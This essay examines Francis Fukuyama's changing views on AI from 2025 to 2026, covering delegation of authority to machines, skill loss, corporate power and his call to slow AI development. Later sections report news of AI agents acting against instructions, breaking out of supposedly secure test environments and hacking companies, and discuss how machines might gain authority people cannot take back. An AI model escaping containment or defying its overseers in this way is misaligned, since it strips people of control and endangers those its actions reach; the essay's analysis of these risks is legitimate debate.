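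Fukuyama wrote that learning more about AI had made him better appreciate its dangers. He first described deliberate misuse, saying his Instagram feed was full of fabricated building collapses and fake videos of Trump's celebrity supporters admitting they had been wrong. He thought criminals could also use AI to empty bank accounts or attack basic infrastructure. He then discussed delegation, writing in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments at Persuasion that "there is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control", so every organisation has to trade one for the other. On the podcast page he predicts that "we are going to delegate too much authority to machines", and he called the existential threat real. In his 2023 conversation with Fasting he had named only dangers to democracy.

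The theory fits agentic AI closely. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, explains that people give such a system a goal and some constraints and leave it to find the means, which is very nearly how Auftragstaktik works. A driverless taxi is useful only if the passenger gives up control over its individual actions, and it has to avoid accidents without waiting for a human to approve. One of Fukuyama's readers applied the same reasoning to war, arguing that no president could gather a cabinet in time to answer hypersonic missiles, so governments would program the response in advance.

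People may not notice how much they have handed over to machines. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose control, because each step can feel like a convenience. As a small example, Fukuyama told Mounk that he used to write programs several thousand lines long, but has forgotten much of the coding he knew now that he asks the AI system Claude to make the changes he wants.

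Extinction would require three more things: the machines would need authority over something essential, such as weapons or power grids; people would have to be unable to take it back; and the machines would have to use it in ways that people could not survive. Fukuyama's theory gives good reasons to expect the first. It offers some support for the second, since people who stop doing a job forget how to do it, and rulers who no longer needed soldiers or workers would have less reason to listen to them. It gives little reason to expect the third, which depends on what the machines would do with their power.

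Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and author whose forecasts about robotaxis Fukuyama later recommended, called this part of Fukuyama's argument "a wild exaggeration" in a comment at Persuasion. He argued that AI systems want nothing and cannot go rogue in the usual sense, so the danger comes from people who use them maliciously. But an agent that wants nothing can still do great harm if it has enough authority and misreads an instruction, and Kaplan himself accepted that badly managed agents could cause a lot of damage. He was right that Fukuyama had not shown how such damage would lead to extinction. His other reassurance, that agentic AI was "pretty much nowhere yet" and would take 10 to 20 years to mature, now looks much weaker, because Fukuyama was using it for his own programming about a year later.

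### Whether capable machines should have more authority

Fukuyama's rule that autonomy should match capacity seems to support giving authority to machines, which he fears. If the Federal Reserve's staff merit autonomy because they have doctorates, then by the same rule a machine that outperforms those economists should have even more autonomy.

Fukuyama could reply that machines lack the relevant capacity. He had told Walker that political intelligence depends on context and experience, and in the superintelligence column he complained that people in Silicon Valley overrate intelligence. Someone who mistakes high intelligence for good judgment will give a machine more authority than Fukuyama's rule allows. This reply connects his two arguments well, but it protects people only while machines remain poor at practical judgment.

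A better reply is that delegation had always depended on trust as well as capacity. One Persuasion reader quoted Fukuyama's phrase about a subordinate "whose judgment and loyalty you trust". Fukuyama had also told Walker that Toyota's system requires trust, and in his Stanford talk he treated trust and shared values as ways of controlling people who have autonomy. An army can rely on a lieutenant partly because it trained him and can court-martial him. It could test a machine's competence fairly easily, but good behaviour during a test does not prove that the machine will stay loyal when the stakes are higher. Fukuyama had raised a similar difficulty about consciousness when he told Walker that nobody can tell from a machine's behaviour what it feels.

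With loyalty included, the rule permits only as much delegation as people can justify by both the machine's ability and its loyalty. A brilliant machine of unknown loyalty should get less authority than a fairly good one that people have strong reasons to trust. The Toyota example suggests that authority should also depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A worker who pulled the cord by mistake stopped production and lost the company some output, but nobody can undo firing a weapon by mistake. An organisation could therefore let machines halt a dangerous process long before it let them start one.

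Like Fukuyama, the reader who quoted him on loyalty had advocated middleware, and he or she proposed extending it to AI agents. People would choose personal agents from an open market, and independent auditors would check that the agents served their users and not the companies that built them. This addresses one kind of disloyalty, but it would not help much if the auditors could not tell how an agent would behave once it had real power.

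### Alex Stamos and the case for computer security

In October 2025, Fukuyama discussed the risk of AI catastrophe with the political scientists Jeff Kaplow and Marcus Holmes on the Cheap Talk podcast, according to William & Mary's *IR scholar Francis Fukuyama joins the Cheap Talk Podcast*. They also discussed authoritarianism and European security.

On 11 December, Fukuyama hosted Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, on his podcast. In the 42-minute episode, Persuasion's *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*, Stamos argues that recent advances in AI threaten computer security, and that these threats are "much more dangerous and urgent" than the existential ones many people fear.

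Fukuyama had already accepted part of this in June, when he listed bank theft and attacks on infrastructure among the misuses of AI before discussing the delegation of authority to machines. The claim that such misuse is "urgent" is also easier to defend than the claim that it is "more dangerous". Criminals can already use AI against computer systems, which is a good reason to work on defences first, but this does not show that a later loss of control would do less harm.

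The two dangers also overlap. An AI agent that can read its owner's email and make payments is useful because it has the owner's authority, but an attacker who takes control of it gets that authority too. The more power people delegate to such agents, the more damage a single break-in can do. Fukuyama's advice to limit delegation would reduce the threat that worries Stamos, even if Stamos is right that extinction is a distraction.

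## 2026: the power of technology companies and the case for slowing AI

During 2026 Fukuyama stopped advising people to wait and see what AI would do and began asking governments to slow it down. In Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), an interview for the university's MatchPoints conference, he said the greatest fear was inequality, with a few people becoming "fabulously rich" while others lost their livelihoods to machines. He saw the same gap opening between countries, since those that lead in AI would become much more powerful than those without it. But he said "we simply don't know" whether AI will eliminate a lot of service work, as many people expected, or complement what workers already do and leave them better off.

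He sounded surer in August, when he told Mounk that people were understating the coming job losses and that many of those promoting AI were playing them down. A year earlier, he had mostly rejected Walker's suggestion that useful work might run out. He gave Mounk no employment figures, but argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every part of a modern economy, and that much of the American economy consists of office work. This is a reason to think AI could affect many jobs, but it doesn't settle whether AI will replace or help the people who do them, a question he had left open at Aarhus.

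### Dependence on AI and lost skills

The conversation with Mounk began with Fukuyama's hobbies. He builds furniture, computers and robots, partly to depend less on large technology companies. He said most people who think they are good with technology only know how to operate a company's software. He dislikes Apple because it makes its machines hard to open and repair. When his PC's operating system failed, he took the computer apart, reinstalled the system and put everything back together.

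He fears that AI will make this dependence much worse and produce a generation that can do almost nothing without it. He said that many young people already cannot read a paper map, so they would struggle to cross town if satellite navigation failed.

Fukuyama's own programming is his best evidence, though it supports both sides. He had written a database program without using SQL, the standard language for databases, and later needed to move the data to a sturdier system. He said he could not have done it without ChatGPT and then Claude, but his own coding has faded since he began to rely on Claude. Whether a technology builds or erodes skill seems to depend on how people use it. Fukuyama learned robotics, for example, by watching YouTube videos and then doing the work himself.

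Mounk suggested that lost skills might come back quickly, as his Spanish does when he visits Spain. Fukuyama doubted that this was true of complicated software. He had once built a virtual Georgian house, including furniture he designed and the morning light that fell on it, and he said he could not do it now without relearning the programs.

One professor forgetting a skill does little harm while other people still have it, but a whole country can lose skills too, as Fukuyama says happened in American manufacturing. Companies moved production to East Asia because it was cheaper there, and he blames economists for encouraging them. He thinks the economists overlooked how much designers depend on the people who make things, and on suppliers who know the designers well enough to adjust a part. He does not regard the loss as inevitable, because Japan and Germany kept more of their mechanical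 skills.

By the same reasoning, a company that gives all its junior programmers' work to AI might save money every year but find after a decade that it has no senior programmers who can check the results. The delegation Fukuyama warned about in 2025 would then be harder to reverse, because nobody would remember how to do the work.

Fukuyama's model for coping is Ukraine, which had to improvise drones and a system for coordinating its forces after Russia's 2022 invasion. But Ukraine could do this without most of its people becoming engineers, as long as it had enough skilled ones. A country worried about dependence on AI could make sure some people keep practising the most important skills, such as running a power grid by hand. That would be far easier than persuading everyone to take up robotics.

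### From economies of scale to political power

Fukuyama's main political argument to Mounk starts from economies of scale, which exist when a company's average costs fall as it serves more customers. He thinks they explain why companies such as Meta and Google grew so large, because software is much easier to expand than manufacturing. A simple formula shows why:

average cost per user = F ÷ q + c

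Here F is the cost of creating the product, q is the number of users and c is the cost of serving each one. For ordinary software, c is close to zero, so the average cost falls towards zero as the number of users grows. Fukuyama noted that AI differs a little because it needs large data centres, so c is not negligible.

Suppose a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to develop and $50 per user per year to run. Spread over one year, the average cost per user is $150 for a company with 10 million users, $60 for one with 100 million and $52 for one with 500 million. The smallest company cannot compete on price, but the middle one nearly can. Economies of scale are therefore a good reason to expect a handful of giant AI companies, but a weaker reason to expect a single winner. There would be fewer competitors if each new model cost much more to develop than the last, and more if rivals could copy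 models cheaply. At the Stanford panel Fukuyama moderated in 2024, David Lobell said such copying was already happening.

Fukuyama then predicted that the rewards would go to the people at the top of the AI companies, while people in the middle of the income scale, who work at computers, would lose their livelihoods. Some people at the bottom would be safer, he said, because the economy would still need plumbers and electricians. These tradespeople may be less safe than he thinks, since office workers who lost their jobs could retrain and compete with them, pushing down pay.

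Job losses from AI and the concentration of wealth in AI companies are separate problems, although Fukuyama presents them together. If competition made AI almost free, its makers would earn little, but employers would have even more reason to replace their staff. Breaking up the largest companies could reduce their owners' wealth and political influence without saving any office jobs.

The last step in Fukuyama's argument is that wealth becomes power. He told Mounk that inequality could reach a point where "the state itself may not be able to counterbalance" private companies. He compared this to the late nineteenth century, when cartels and monopolies such as the Standard Oil Trust dominated American industries. Their dominance led to a political reaction and antitrust law, which the government used to break up some of the largest concentrations of wealth. He was not sure that future governments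 would have the power to do the same.

The comparison is more encouraging than he allows. The federal government spent a far smaller share of national income in 1911 than it does today, yet it still broke up Standard Oil. But the breakup came 21 years after Congress passed the main antitrust law in 1890. Fukuyama expects AI to move faster than earlier technologies, so a response that took two decades might come too late.

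A recent case also suggests that Washington still has plenty of power over AI companies. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful class of models. The order applied to the company's own foreign employees, and it included Claude Fable 5, a toned-down consumer version. Froman called it a de facto ban and could not use Fable 5 himself. The episode fits Fukuyama's fear at Aarhus better than his fear in August, because people all over the world lost access almost at once through a decision their own governments had no part in.

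A government that can stop a company cannot necessarily regulate it well. Fukuyama told Mounk that the United States has been stuck since the 1980s in what economists call a low-level equilibrium: people distrust the government and resist paying taxes, so it lacks the money to do its job, which confirms their distrust. Such a government can still issue a ban, but it will find it harder to hire experts who can examine a model and judge whether a ban is necessary.

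### Mounk's challenge

Mounk asked whether *The End of History* had described only one technological age. He suggested that if AI remakes the economy, it might remove the conditions that liberal democracy depends on. People might then, he said, abandon liberal democracy or change it so much that it would need another name.

Fukuyama accepted the premise, saying that technology had always been at the core of his account of history and that the level of technology defines the social order. Agriculture allowed the first states to form in river valleys such as the Nile, and those states were hierarchical and could enslave people. Industrial mass production later favoured centralised power, which is why Stalin could achieve such rapid growth in the 1930s by copying American and European factories. Fukuyama had expected personal computers to spread power out again, but social media changed his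 mind. He said that AI now favours scale and that the resulting concentration of wealth is "bad for democracy."

This explains how AI could weaken liberal democracy, but it does not answer Mounk's question about what would follow. Fukuyama did not say whether he expected people to give the system up or transform it, or whether either outcome would refute his thesis. His thesis is that no other system meets human needs better. That could remain true even if few countries managed to keep liberal democracy, but it would no longer give much reason to expect democracy to spread.

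He could have given a fuller answer by using the two forces in his original theory, economic and military competition and the desire for recognition. Rulers needed workers for mass production and soldiers for large armies, so they had to give ordinary people some of what they wanted. If machines could do both jobs, rulers would no longer have that reason to make concessions. People would still want recognition as equals, but they would have less power to demand it. Fukuyama had also told Walker that people see their salary as proof that society values them. Mass unemployment could therefore increase their desire for recognition while taking away their leverage.

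There is also a case against such a gloomy conclusion. American democracy and Soviet communism both used mass production, so the technology did not determine a country's political system. Fukuyama's forecast about personal computers failed, which is a reason to doubt any prediction that a technology will lead directly to a particular form of government. Politics can change the result, as antitrust law did. Fukuyama made a similar point about democracy in Dalmia (2026), *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*. He warned that pessimism can become "something of a self-fulfilling prophecy" because people who lose faith in democracy stop voting and supporting its institutions.

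### The change of mind in September

In September 2026 Fukuyama announced in a Substack essay that he had changed his mind about AI. He had become more sceptical of accelerationists, who want AI developed fast and expect enormous economic gains from it, and more open to some of the scenarios of doomers, his word for people who expect AI to bring disaster. *Fukujama promenio stav o veštačkoj inteligenciji* (2026), a Serbian news report on the essay, says he had doubted apocalyptic warnings for years until a series of incidents over the previous six months. He now thought states urgently needed to slow the technology down and regulate it more firmly.

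Fukuyama cited in particular the arrival of Mythos, the class of Anthropic models that the US government had restricted in June, and an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

Other reports of AI escaping human control were accumulating. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, described a string of news stories about AI agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, discussed a hack by OpenAI agents that broke containment during testing, and objected to a viral account that he thought read like science fiction. He considered anxiety about AI rational but called the public conversation that September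 "absurd and irresponsible".

In 2025 Fukuyama warned that people would hand too much authority to machines, which assumes that people decide how much to hand over. An agent that breaks out of a test environment gets access that nobody gave it, so limiting delegation would not be enough. Developers would also need to contain their systems securely. Such breakouts also weaken Jerry Kaplan's assurance that AI cannot go rogue in the usual sense. But they do not show how AI would eliminate humanity or what its motive would be. Fukuyama's 2025 argument left this out, and one reader at Persuasion asked for a detailed account of it.

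The change was also less abrupt than the essay's announcement suggests, because Fukuyama had already called the existential threat real in his 2025 column on delegation. His advice changed more than his view of the danger, since at Aarhus he had still recommended waiting to observe AI's effects. Slowing AI can be compatible with that earlier advice, because it would give people more time to observe, but waiting without slowing down makes sense only if society can repair the damage afterwards.

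Fukuyama can consistently expect AI to disappoint the accelerationists and still fear that it will do serious harm. One reason is that destruction usually requires much less cooperation than construction. Bringing clean water to Dhaka takes money, land, workers and the consent of many people, which intelligence alone cannot supply, but an attacker who wants to shut down a water system may need only access to its controls. Replacing an office worker with AI also requires no such construction project.

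The headline of the Serbian report quotes him as predicting a political revolt. Under his theory of recognition, mass job losses would be a plausible cause.

### Who would do the slowing

Fukuyama's call for a slowdown came shortly after similar calls from the industry. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

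Fukuyama wants a negotiated slowdown, which fits his warning to Fasting in 2023 that a country regulating AI alone might fall behind China. The companies have a similar problem, since each loses ground if it slows down and its rivals do not. But an agreement among the companies alone would look like the cartels that antitrust law exists to prevent, because a few dominant firms would be agreeing to compete less. Government supervision could help by making the terms public and checking that the companies keep to them.

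In August Fukuyama doubted that future governments would be able to control these companies, but in September he was relying on governments to do so. The two positions are compatible if he thinks governments have the power now but may lose it later. In that case, his fear about the companies is a reason to act soon.

A reader at Persuasion doubted that the current US government would regulate in the public interest, arguing that private interests, including technology billionaires, had almost completely captured it. Another used Fukuyama's most famous idea to argue against regulation, writing that democracies may "internalize the logic of authoritarian governance" if they respond to AI with advance approval of models, central licensing and emergency decisions by the executive. The export order against Anthropic supports that worry somewhat. But advance approval need not be authoritarian,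 and secrecy and unchecked discretion are more dangerous than the requirement itself. The United States has long required advance approval for medicines, under published rules and with a right to go to court.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Fukuyama's work on bureaucracy suggests a similar solution, an AI regulator as expert and independent as the Federal Reserve. Such a regulator would be harder for a president or a company to direct, but it would have to compete for experts with AI companies, which can pay far more.

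### The cost of delay

Slowing a technology also delays its benefits, and Fukuyama's critics think he gives those benefits too little weight. In his introduction to *Cosplaying as the Last Man*, a November interview about Fukuyama's memoir *In the Realm of the Last Man*, Hanania (2026) disagreed with Fukuyama about life extension, anti-ageing medicine and genetic engineering. He called Fukuyama's concerns legitimate but thought the benefits were large enough that people should find ways to manage the problems "short of accepting disease and death". Walker had made a similar point about life extension in 2025.

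The same objection applies to AI. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die during a slowdown who would otherwise have lived. Fukuyama has a better reply here than he does on life extension. A society that came to regret longer lives could change its rules on retirement or limit how long people hold office. If people lost control of very capable machines, they might never get it back. That justifies some delay, provided the risk is large enough and the slowdown reduces it.

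By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of the proposals would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.
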